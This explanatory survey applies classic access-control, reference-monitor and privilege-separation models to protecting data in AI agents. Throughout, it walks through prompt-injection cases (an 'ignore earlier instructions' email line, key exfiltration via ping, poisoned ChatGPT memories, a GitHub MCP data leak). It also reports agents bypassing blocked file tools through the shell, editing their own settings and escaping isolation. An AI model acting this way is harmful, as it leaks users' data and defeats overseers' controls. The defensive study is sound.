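# Access control and information-flow security models as precedents for protecting data in AI agents

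## What does an agent do with private data, and which ideas from computer security apply?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading data and acting through tools on a user's behalf. Users connect agents to mailboxes, calendars, shared drives and code repositories. An agent that can read a private file and send messages can send the file's contents to someone who should not see them, as can any ordinary program with those two abilities.

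Computer security researchers have studied how to protect data in ordinary software for more than half a century. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), which the department used to rate commercial systems, traces the department's interest to a 1967 task force on protecting classified information in computers shared by many users. Over the following decades, researchers developed security models that let a program use data without trusting the program not to leak it. Since 2024, several research groups and one large vendor, Microsoft, have adapted some of those security models for systems that use language models.

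### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how an application turns it into an agent. The application first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives as input for its next output. The context includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and a description of each available tool and its parameters. The model then writes either a reply to the user, which ends the process, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside operation such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. The application parses the request, runs the operation, appends the result to the conversation history and passes the whole history back to the model.

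To send an email, the model writes a request that ordinary code carries out or refuses, so a check can be placed outside the model. The history also keeps growing, so whatever the agent read in the second round is still in the context in the tenth and can affect any request the model writes then.

Each message in the history is marked as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool, but the application flattens all of this into a single string before the model processes it. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) notes that every token (a word or piece of a word) goes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network that lets one token influence the processing of another. Nothing built into that mechanism separates instructions from data.

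Older systems do have such a separation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives two examples. Processors can mark regions of memory as data that must never run as code, and database libraries let a programmer fix the text of a query before the user's input is added, so the input cannot become a command. Agent developers put delimiters and role markers around untrusted text for the same purpose. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these markers as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary, because the model has only been trained to follow them and may fail to.

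### Two messages in one inbox

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 post on adding protections to the company's agent products, gives an example. Alex asks an assistant to handle the unanswered messages in an inbox. One message, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but is not yet allowed to see them. The assistant reads both messages and starts writing replies.

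Suppose Marco asks how the quarter went. The figures are in the assistant's context, and the developers trained the model to answer promptly and accurately, so the assistant sends him the numbers without anyone having attacked it. Costa and colleagues note that models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy, with consequences much like those of an attack.

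Now suppose Marco's message contains a line telling the assistant to disregard its earlier instructions and attach the latest sales report. This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in data an agent reads so that the model treats it as instructions. Marco could do this without access to the model or to Alex's account, and so could a stranger who knows Alex's address. In the threat model of Costa and colleagues, the attacker can only tamper with data that the agent's tools fetch and observe the effects of some tool calls, which is enough for this attack.

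Training the model to ignore every instruction that arrives in data would defeat the purpose of a mail assistant, since answering mail consists largely of acting on what other people have written. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer's agent told to summarize an issue on a code-hosting site. The agent reads there that the issue depends on a second one, so it summarizes both. The text has changed the agent's task, and the user is better off for it. According to the paper, this differs from an injection in where the text came from and how far it changes the task, neither of which the model can reliably establish from the text alone.

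Microsoft's rule of thumb for designers is that a model's mistake or an attacker's injection can make an agent do anything it could do at a user's request. If that is right, a filter that looks for malicious text covers only part of the problem. The first version of Marco's message contains no malicious text, but the figures still leak.

### The vocabulary of protection

Computer security describes situations like this with a few terms, most of which were already standard when the Department of Defense put them in its glossary. A *subject* is an active party, such as a person or a running process, that causes information to flow or changes the state of the system. An *object* is a passive thing that contains or receives information. The assistant is a subject, and the two messages and the outgoing reply are objects. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder,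 1975) defines a *principal* as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability. Alex is a principal. If the assistant logs in with Alex's credentials and asks to send the figures to Marco, the mail server treats the request as Alex's and cannot distinguish Alex's decision from the assistant's error.

A *policy* states what is allowed, for instance that only Alex and Priya may learn the figures, and a *mechanism* enforces it. Either can fail on its own. Even a flawless mechanism does not protect the figures if the policy omits them. If a good policy is written only in the assistant's standing instructions, the only thing enforcing it is the model's tendency to comply.

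Policies protect both *confidentiality*, which means that information does not reach the wrong destinations, and *integrity*, which means that it does not come from the wrong sources. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) credits the computer scientist Kenneth Biba with observing that the two are mirror images and that a system can enforce both by controlling information flows. Confidentiality fails when the assistant tells Marco the figures by mistake. If it does so because of Marco's hidden line, integrity has failed first, because text from an untrusted source has steered a consequential action.

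To enforce either property a system needs to know something about each piece of data, and it records this in a *label*. For integrity the label can be as simple as "trusted" or "untrusted". For confidentiality it can be the set of people who may read the data. Data that the agent derives from several sources takes the *join* of their labels, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up to the work of Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, spell out what this means in practice. Anything that draws on even one untrusted source is untrusted, and the join of two reader sets is their intersection. With the two messages in the inbox, the reply comes out as

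{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco is not in the resulting set, so the assistant may not send him the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, its label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the assistant could have sent the reply. But the rule sometimes blocks more than it needs to. Priya is not in {Alex} either, so once the assistant has read Marco's message, it may not reply to her without asking Alex, even if the reply contains nothing from Marco's message.

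Access control models also differ in who sets the rules. Under *discretionary* access control, the owner of an object decides who may use it, and in the Department of Defense's definition, a subject that has access can pass it on to others. Email works roughly this way. Once Priya's message is in the inbox, Alex can forward it to anyone, and so can any program acting as Alex. This leaves room for a *Trojan horse*, which the glossary defines as a useful program with hidden functions that exploit the legitimate rights of whoever runs it. An agent under injection behaves much like one, except that the hidden function arrives by email after the user has started the program. Under *mandatory* access control, the system compares the labels on objects with the formal clearances of users, and neither users nor their programs can override the result. A company could mark unreleased results as closed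 to everyone outside a named group. If Marco were outside that group, Alex's assistant could not send him the results even with Alex's approval.

The last term, *trusted computing base*, refers to the components that must work correctly for the policy to hold. "Trusted" here means that the policy depends on a component, whether or not that component is reliable. If only the model's discretion keeps the figures from Marco, the model is part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues find this situation usual in agents and troubling, because the model behaves probabilistically and nobody can fully inspect it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore excludes the model from the trusted computing base, leaving the operating system, the isolation machinery, the policy, any labels with the code that propagates them, and a reference monitor, which permits or rejects each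 action according to the policy.

Costa and colleagues and Kolluri and colleagues instead assume a trusted model and hostile data sources, although their policy checks also run outside the model. This assumption matters less for checks that don't use the model than for parts of the design that rely on the model behaving as intended.

### Reading a message and passing it on

*Access control* determines whether a subject may access an object, in this case whether the assistant may open Priya's message. *Information-flow control* determines where the message's contents, and anything derived from them, may go afterwards.

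Access control, which every mail system already has, cannot prevent the leak on its own without also blocking useful work, because the assistant needs each permission behind the leak. It has to open Priya's and Marco's messages to answer them, and it has to be able to send mail to answer anyone. A ban on writing to Marco would stop harmless replies along with the harmful one. A more promising variant starts a fresh session for each message, so that the assistant never has the figures in its context while it writes to Marco. That works when the messages are unrelated, but it prevents the assistant from using one message to help answer another, which is much of the reason for having it read a whole inbox.

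Sabelfeld and Myers argue that, for ordinary programs, access control restricts the release of information from its container but not where the information goes afterward. Protecting a secret file by access control alone would mean granting access only to programs that will not leak it, and access-control mechanisms cannot identify those programs. Protecting the inbox requires something closer to *confinement*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in their glossary as letting a borrowed program have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information.

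*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real agents and classes every one as, among other things, a failure of secure information flow. In one, an attacker hid instructions in a code file that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, read. The agent opened a local file of secret keys and then ran the network command "ping" with a key built into the address, so that looking up the address sent the key to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had listed "ping" as harmless. The paper uses the eleven cases to illustrate principles, so the count does not show how common such failures are, and narrower permissions would also have helped in this case. Access control is still needed to limit what an agent can reach, but it cannot control what the agent does with data it must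 be able to read.

### A discreet model or an outside rule

Many current agents rely on the user to approve their actions. Kolluri and colleagues describe GitHub Copilot Chat as reading without approval but requesting it before other tool calls. Alex could likewise approve each outgoing message, but people who confirm dozens of routine requests stop reading them, and an assistant that needs constant confirmation saves little work. Without a person checking every step, the figures can be protected either by training the model not to disclose them inappropriately or by enforcing a rule outside the model.

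Training has an advantage because discretion depends on circumstances. A good colleague can easily judge whether Marco may hear that the quarter went "fine", but a rule about labels handles such cases badly. However, Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical assurance, which depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. Even if a monitor correctly refuses 99 percent of improper requests, an attacker can search for the remaining 1 percent and use it repeatedly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The conjecture rests on a long record of broken defences.

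A rule outside the model applies in the same way however persuasive the text in the context is. But somebody has to write a policy that captures what Alex and Priya want, and enforcing the policy correctly does not show that it does. The enforcement mechanism can also have flaws. In 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, they got around their isolation through infrastructure that their isolated environment shared with other systems. Rules also block legitimate work, and Kolluri and colleagues cite reductions in completed tasks of up to 30 percent.

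That figure comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) that gives agents 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking environments. It pairs these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases, though *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the count at over 900. AgentDojo measures how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker achieves the goal. Fixed code checks the results. Every security case involves an attacker, so AgentDojo does not count it as a security failure when an agent volunteers the figures to Marco, who is merely curious.

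Computer security also has a longer record with rules outside the program. Designers of secure systems assumed from early on that the program handling the data might be faulty or hostile, and asked what the rest of the system would have to guarantee.

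## What must a reference monitor guarantee, and where would it sit in an agent?

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, partly because running a separate machine for each level of secrecy was expensive. A panel of ten specialists reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) that no computer on the market could do this safely if users could also write programs. Until then the Air Force had mostly guarded the computer and its communication lines and cleared every user for the most secret data on the machine, so it did not need to monitor users once they had access.

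Once users with lower clearances share the machine, the danger is a malicious user who has a legitimate account. Only the operating system keeps one user's programs away from another's data, and this user's programs can probe it for a flaw that gives control of the whole machine. Manufacturers had assumed a friendly environment in which violations were accidents, so their controls could contain a faulty program but not a hostile one. As far as the panel knew, testers called "tiger teams" had succeeded every time they tried to break into a system. Anderson adds that a failed attempt would only have left the system's security unknown.

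The study's second volume describes a case closer to prompt injection, in which some users only send queries to an application and never write programs. Anderson warns that someone could still have built a "trap door" into the application that a particular string of input characters would activate. Nobody has to plant a trap door in a language model, because the model already tends to follow instructions in its input.

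### Tamper-proof, always invoked and small

The study proposes a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a matrix with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted operations, such as reading or writing, in the cells. Anderson requires that the hardware and software performing the check be tamper-proof, that the system always invoke them, and that they be small enough to analyze and test completely.

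If the mechanism is not tamper-proof, a hostile program can change the list the check uses before making its request, and the check will approve it. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs can reach anything. They then become part of the security mechanism, so they must also be tamper-proof and small, and they add to the code that somebody has to verify. A mechanism too large to analyse might work perfectly, but nobody could establish that it does, so the Air Force would have no grounds for certifying it.

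Honeywell's HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system met none of the three requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple form of reference monitoring. But a program had to call the operating system's supervisor to read or write a file, and most of the supervisor ran with this confinement switched off. If the supervisor is considered the monitor instead, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and testers had already broken through it several times.

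Saltzer and Schroeder turned "always invoked" into a general design principle, *complete mediation*, which requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. They also recommended keeping the design as simple and small as possible, and denying access unless a rule permits it. Complete mediation is demanding because "every access" includes indirect access. Checking who opens a file gives little protection if a second program can open it and send its contents to any user who requests them.

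The reference monitor also depends on things it does not provide. Anderson assumes that the system reliably identifies each user, that someone protects the premises and the communication lines, and that the hardware works. An agent that logs in with Alex's credentials makes the assumption about identity less safe.

### Between the model and its tools

In an agent, the model takes the place of the untrusted program. It has legitimate access and can request anything its tools offer. The natural place for the monitor is between the application's receipt of a tool call and its execution. The policy should be stored where the model cannot modify it, and enforcement must not depend on whether the model has read it.

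Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, lay out such a design. The model may only propose actions from a finite list, for instance sending an email with a recipient, a subject and a body. A policy checker that contains no language model then evaluates a fixed function

σ: A × T × Context → {allow, deny},

where A is the list of actions, T covers the types of their parameters, and the context includes the user's identity and the labels on the data. If the result is "allow", a separate piece of code turns the proposal into a real call to the mail server. Alex's assistant could propose sending Marco the sales figures as often as it liked, with any justification, and the checker would compare the recipient with the label and refuse.

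Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem that no output of the model can cause an action that σ denies. The theorem assumes that σ is implemented correctly and that every action passes through it, but a designer would mostly want to know whether those assumptions hold. The paper proposes targets, such as decisions within 50 milliseconds and wrongful blocks in under 5 percent of cases, but reports no measurements.

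How hard the monitor is to build depends on which tools the agent has. Anderson thought a secure query system was feasible even on the computers of the time, provided that users had only the query facilities and could not write programs. An agent with five narrow tools resembles that query system. Giving the agent a *shell*, a tool that runs any command the model writes, makes it more like the general-purpose machine that worried the panel.

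Suppose Alex's company skips the monitor and instead tells the assistant, in its standing instructions, never to send unreleased figures outside the finance group. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) measures such rules against the 1972 requirements. The model may fail to apply the rule, so the check is not guaranteed to happen. Marco's message is part of the same input as the rule, and text in the message can override the rule. No one can verify the rule in advance, because its effect depends on the model. The paper's audit gives partial credit on the first requirement, and none on the other two, to methods that train a model to rank the developer's instructions above other text. A written rule may still make leaks rarer.

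### What three coding agents enforce

Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged mode, which operating systems reserve for their core, the kernel. *Ring-0 by Default* takes its name from the claim that a model's output runs with the full authority of the person who started the agent. Li and colleagues looked in current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks. They judged 11 essentially equivalent and 65 missing. Another 26 had the function without dependable protection, because the protection relied on the model's compliance or on a check that another route avoided. The remaining 14 worked so differently that the usual security reasoning did not carry over. The verdicts on 84 of the 116 rest only on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design.

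The researchers tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, all connected to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. Each run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the surrounding software would block an action regardless of what a model chose. In others, the model chose the tool calls, usually in five runs per setting. The researchers judged the outcome by the container's final state and ignored what the tools reported.

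Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in "bypass" mode, which turns approval requests off, but a shell command could write to the same location. In all five runs with the real model, the model wrote the file through the shell on its own, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. Similarly, the built-in web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address, but a shell command reached an internal server under all three products.

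The agents could also tamper with the controls meant to constrain them. Li and colleagues showed that each could rewrite its own settings file in bypass mode, but did not test whether the agent would adopt the change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an earlier attack in which the coding agent Amp did adopt such a change. Injected text made Amp add commands to the list of those it could run without approval. All three products tested in *Ring-0 by Default* also trusted their own saved conversations. When the researchers inserted a forged record in the right format and resumed the session, the software passed it to the model as a message from the user in all eight runs for each product.

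One experiment shows the difference between restraint and enforcement. Researchers asked the agents to read a secret, such as an access key, from another program's settings in memory. Codex CLI's agent printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code's in four of five, while Gemini CLI's masked it in all five. No check in the software accounted for the difference. Someone who had watched only Gemini CLI might have concluded that the software enforced the masking, when the model had masked the secret without being forced to.

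The study does not measure how often attacks succeed, and a result seen in five runs out of five is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent. Many of the starkest findings come from bypass mode, which users have to select. In their normal modes, Codex CLI runs inside a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel, and Claude Code asks for approval. A sandbox around the whole process can also cover the shell, so the failures are evidence against checks attached to single tools more than against monitors in general. Of the 25 mechanisms tested, 16 behaved as predicted, 7 needed a more precise description, and 2 existed in a weak form although the analysis had found none.

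### Five principles and a false memory

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks that researchers have demonstrated on real products. Its five principles overlap with the 1972 requirements, and the table shows how many of the attacks the paper marks under each principle.

| Principle | What it demands | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A component holds only the permissions its task needs | 6 | The programming agent Devin used a testing tool to expose its whole file system on the internet |
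| Tamper resistance | Attackers cannot alter the trusted components | 2 | ChatGPT stored an attacker's instructions among its memories |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 | An encoded script in an uploaded file ran in a DeepSeek user's browser and stole a login token |
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data does not reach untrusted places, even indirectly | 11 | OpenAI's Operator copied personal details from a logged-in site to an attacker's page |
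| Human weak link | The design allows for people's mistakes | 2 | Instructions on a web page led an agent to paste a hidden command into a terminal |

The paper recommends keeping the trusted computing base minimal but does not list smallness as a separate principle. The classification also involves judgment, so the counts are approximate. The paper's table leaves out a violation of least privilege that the text describes in the ChatGPT attack, and two more violations that it describes in an attack on the code editor Cursor.

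In the ChatGPT attack, several principles failed at once. ChatGPT can save notes about a user, called memories, and use them in later conversations. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that hidden instructions in a document or website could make ChatGPT's macOS app save a false memory. That memory made ChatGPT include an invisible image in its replies in every later conversation, long after the user had closed the malicious page. The image's web address contained the user's conversation, so when the app fetched the image, it sent the conversation to the attacker's server.

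A monitor could have intervened before the memory changed, since text from a website should not enter a store that ChatGPT treats as the user's own preferences. It could also have intervened when the app contacted a server unrelated to the user's request. Neither event looks much like a dangerous tool call, because saving a preference seems harmless and displaying an image is part of how an app shows a finished reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore draws the boundary around every interface through which an agent reaches protected resources, including network traffic and changes to stored state.

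### From intentions to network requests

A monitor may intercept every action and still lack the information to interpret it. In a conventional computer, the kernel decides which files a browser may write, and the browser decides which cookies go to which website. Each layer has the information it needs for its own decision. An agent translates a request like "deal with my inbox" directly into commands and web requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result a *semantic gap* between the level at which people state policies and the level at which software has to enforce them. For example, Alex cares whether Marco learns the figures, but the monitor may detect only an encrypted connection to a mail server.

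CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes an agent whose permissions specified which web service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a more serious example. Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent, ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and could contact only approved internet addresses. One of these was Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. An outside researcher placed a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to that account. The monitor allowed the upload because the address was on the approved list.

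The check in that case tested where the files were going, but it needed to test whose account would receive them. Nobody had bypassed or altered it. Anthropic fixed this with a filter that passes requests to its service only if they carry the session's own credential. Because a list of approved addresses also checks only destinations, it gives the agent every function it can reach through those addresses, and whoever writes the list has to know what those functions are.

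A second language model could narrow the gap by reading the conversation and judging whether an action fits the user's intentions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that no formal specification defines which actions the monitor should allow after a given history, so nobody can prove that it enforces the intended policy. Injected text can also target the monitor. The same problem arises earlier if a model writes the policy from a user's instructions.

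Li and colleagues examined two monitors of this kind, in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both products safely blocked the action every time the researchers simulated a failure of the monitoring model, such as a malformed reply or a lost connection. But both monitors read text that the agent had written, and Codex CLI stored its monitor's verdict in a file that the agent could change. This exposes the monitors to manipulation, but the researchers did not try to trick either one into approving something harmful, so they did not demonstrate a working attack.

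Anthropic reports that Claude Code's monitor stops roughly 83 percent of overeager actions before they run. Users had been approving about 93 percent of permission requests, so an automated reviewer may well do better than tired people. But the monitor still misses about one overeager action in six, which falls far short of what a reference monitor is supposed to guarantee.

### Would a robust model be enough?

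If models resisted injection almost all the time, outside enforcement would be harder to justify, because it takes engineering effort, slows agents down and blocks some legitimate work. Current models are already fairly resistant. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1 percent of single attempts on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan.

After 100 attempts in which the attackers adapted their approach, the figure was 5 to 6 percent. This figure matters more than the first to an attacker who can send unlimited email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous about what they authorize, so even a model that follows them faithfully may get the authorization wrong. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish what a model is inclined to do, which training can influence, from what it is permitted to do. They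 argue that even a perfectly aligned model cannot verify where a piece of text came from.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 illustrates the distinction. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code and asked for help running it. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude Code followed that instruction in 24 of 25 runs. Training the model to distrust instructions in documents would not have helped, because these came from the user, and Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have done the same. Blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped the leak. Anthropic, which trains the model, concludes that protection in the model is not enough on its own.

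The objection still has some force where the policy permits an action. A monitor that lets Alex's assistant write to Priya does not check whether the message is accurate or kind. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts this division of labour, in which models interpret and plan while separate mechanisms authorize protected actions. A small failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that sorts holiday photographs, but a single successful attack on one that holds credentials or unreleased accounts can be irreversible. The case for an outside check on the second kind of agent remains even if models become more robust, unless that robustness is guaranteed.

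### Could a capable agent escape anyway?

The opposite worry is that a capable enough agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, presents the case against relying on an ordinary virtual machine, because it has too many features an agent skilled in hacking can attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the July 2026 Hugging Face incident as a failure of complete mediation, because a shared service could make outside requests on behalf of agents that could not make them directly.

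According to the paper, such escapes show that the enclosure was badly built, not that enclosures cannot work. But after any escape one can point to an access that the monitor failed to check, so no escape could ever count against the principle. The principle is informative only if designers can establish before deployment that no unchecked access exists, which is why it matters that the monitor be small. Researchers have produced such a proof for seL4, a real operating-system kernel, and Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that the requirement can be met. Nobody has done it for the large general-purpose services around most agents.

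Anthropic's experience supports this. The widely used isolation software it relied on held up, but the address filter it had written itself failed in its most consequential incident. Explicit rules at least allow steady improvement. If enforcement works correctly, removing an action from the permitted list leaves every earlier prohibition in place, whereas retraining a model does not guarantee this.

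Even a well-enclosed agent has to keep some channels open. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), observes that email, Slack and shared documents could carry hostile instructions from one personal agent to the next. Closing those channels would make a mail assistant useless. Alex's assistant will therefore keep reading messages from strangers, and the damage a hostile message can do depends on what else the component that reads it is allowed to access.

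## How does splitting privileges limit the harm a misled component can do?

A component can misuse only the rights it holds. Under *least privilege*, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, each program and user gets only the rights the job requires. If Alex wanted only summaries of incoming mail, the assistant could run without permission to send mail, and no message from Marco could then make it email him the sales figures.

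However, a program that answers mail needs both permissions, and many other useful programs need similarly broad rights. For these, designers can use *privilege separation*, which splits the program so that the part exposed to untrusted input has few rights and must request anything more from another part.

### A login server in two parts

OpenSSH is free software for logging in to a computer over the internet. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split its server. Unix distinguishes mainly between ordinary users and the *superuser*, who can do anything on the machine. Before the split, the OpenSSH server ran as the superuser throughout each connection, because it had to prove its identity with a secret key and open a terminal for whoever logged in. The same program also processed everything strangers sent before logging in, so one mistake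 in that code could give a stranger control of the machine.

In the separated version, two processes handle each connection, and the operating system keeps their memory apart. One of them, the monitor, keeps the superuser's rights and starts a child process, which gives up those rights before accepting any data. The child switches to an otherwise unused user identity and can reach only an empty directory in the file system. All network traffic goes through the child. When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks the request and performs the operation itself.

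The interface between the child and the monitor is deliberately narrow. For instance, the child can ask the monitor to sign data with the server's secret key, but no request returns the key. The monitor also tracks the login's progress. At the start it accepts only two requests, each only once. Later it accepts a request to look up the user's name, and it checks a password only after that lookup. It shuts down if it receives an invalid request. An attacker who has taken over the child can still submit a password, as anyone on the internet can, but cannot skip the check.

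After a successful login, the child exports its state and exits, and the monitor starts a new child under the user's identity to continue the session. An attacker who takes over the new child can do only what that user could already do.

With this split, 68 percent of OpenSSH's code, including outside libraries, ran without special privileges. Excluding the libraries, the share was 75 percent. Provos and colleagues estimate from this that two thirds of future programming mistakes would not give an attacker extra rights, assuming mistakes are spread evenly through the code.

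OpenSSH's record of actual flaws is better evidence that splitting privileges limits harm. The split would have contained three earlier flaws that could give an attacker superuser rights, including one in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. It also contained two flaws that were found only after the researchers had built it. They changed only about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines of code and added about 3,000, and the average login time rose only from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds.

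An attacker in control of the child can still exhaust the machine's resources, open network connections or send malformed requests to look for a mistake in the monitor. The monitor therefore needs careful auditing, but it is much smaller than the whole server. OpenSSH's documentation later described the separation as mandatory.

Browsers, like agents, constantly process content from strangers, and their developers adopted the same approach. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) recounts that browsers first relied on access rules between websites. When these proved inadequate, developers added sandboxes and separate processes, most recently with Site Isolation in Chrome. Phone operating systems, and later desktop ones, also isolate applications from each other and let them communicate through defined interfaces.

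### The compiler that overwrote the bills

A program can also do harm when nobody has taken it over, by using its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives a "nearly true" example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to the directory that held the statistics file. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

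Hardy calls the compiler a *confused deputy* because it acted with authority from two sources, the user who ran it and Tymshare, the company that installed it. When it opened a file, it had no way to specify which authority applied. Its code was correct when written and became wrong only when Tymshare gave it the extra permission.

The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. A list of forbidden names would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Narrower permissions would have protected the billing file but not the statistics file, because the compiler had to be able to write to that file and a user could have named it too.

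Hardy's solution is the *capability*, a reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for its statistics file. The user would pass the compiler another for the debugging output, but could pass only one they already held. Ordinary users held none for the billing file, so they could not direct the compiler to it. Because each capability carries its own permission, the compiler would no longer combine a name from one party with a permission from another.

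Unix programs can do something similar by passing open files to each other. In UT Austin's lecture *The Confused Deputy*, a launcher program with limited rights opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. OpenSSH's monitor likewise opens a terminal that its child process is not allowed to open, then passes it to the child. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and permission lists are fundamentally different in a formal model of programs.

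### A public issue and a private salary

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes the most dangerous prompt injections as confused deputy attacks. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, gives a clear example. GitHub stores programmers' code in public and private repositories, and anyone can post an *issue*, such as a bug report, on a public one. Invariant Labs set up a demonstration account with both kinds of repository. It connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, through GitHub's MCP server, a program that lets agents use GitHub's functions as tools.

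The researchers posted an issue on the public repository that contained instructions for the agent. The user then asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues. When the agent read the planted issue, it fetched data from the private repositories and published it in a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

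The issue's author had no access to the private repositories, just as the Tymshare user had no right to overwrite the bills. The agent had access because the server works with the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. Every permission check could succeed, and the attack didn't exploit a bug in the server. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

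Invariant Labs, which sells protection for agents, suggests limiting each session to one repository. This limit would have stopped the attack, and it resembles Hardy's solution because the agent's authority matches the request. But an agent that must use a private code library to fix a public bug needs access to both repositories. Hardy's compiler, given two capabilities, would use each one where its programmers had specified. A language model chooses which tool to use on which data while reading the attacker's text, so it can still misuse separate capabilities. Designers therefore also need to keep that text away from the component that makes the choice.

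### Two models and a controller

Willison proposed splitting privileges between two language models. The *privileged model* receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools. A *controller*, an ordinary program, runs the tools, stores the results and passes messages between the models.

If Alex asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1 and returns only the name to the privileged model, which then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the real text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display $VAR2 to Alex. An injection in the email may manipulate the quarantined model, but that model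 can only write a misleading summary.

The quarantined model has much the same role as OpenSSH's unprivileged child. However, OpenSSH's monitor can safely read the child's requests because it can check that they follow a fixed format. No comparable check can show that a paragraph of text is safe for a language model to read, so the privileged model has to work without seeing the quarantined model's output. Willison allows an exception for answers that ordinary code can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

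Willison himself calls the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. A single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model defeats it. The quarantined model's output could also persuade the user to paste private data into a malicious website. Researchers have nevertheless built on the idea. Microsoft's FIDES system, for example, adds labels to it.

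### A separate model for each application

Wu and colleagues built IsolateGPT to separate the third-party apps that an assistant supports. Without this separation, the apps' descriptions and data would share one context. Each app gets its own process, language model and memory. A central *hub* receives the user's request, decides which app should handle it and passes on only the data the app needs. Apps can communicate with each other only through the hub, in a predefined format, and ordinary code handles the exchange so that injected text cannot redirect it. The user must also consent, either each time or through a standing permission.

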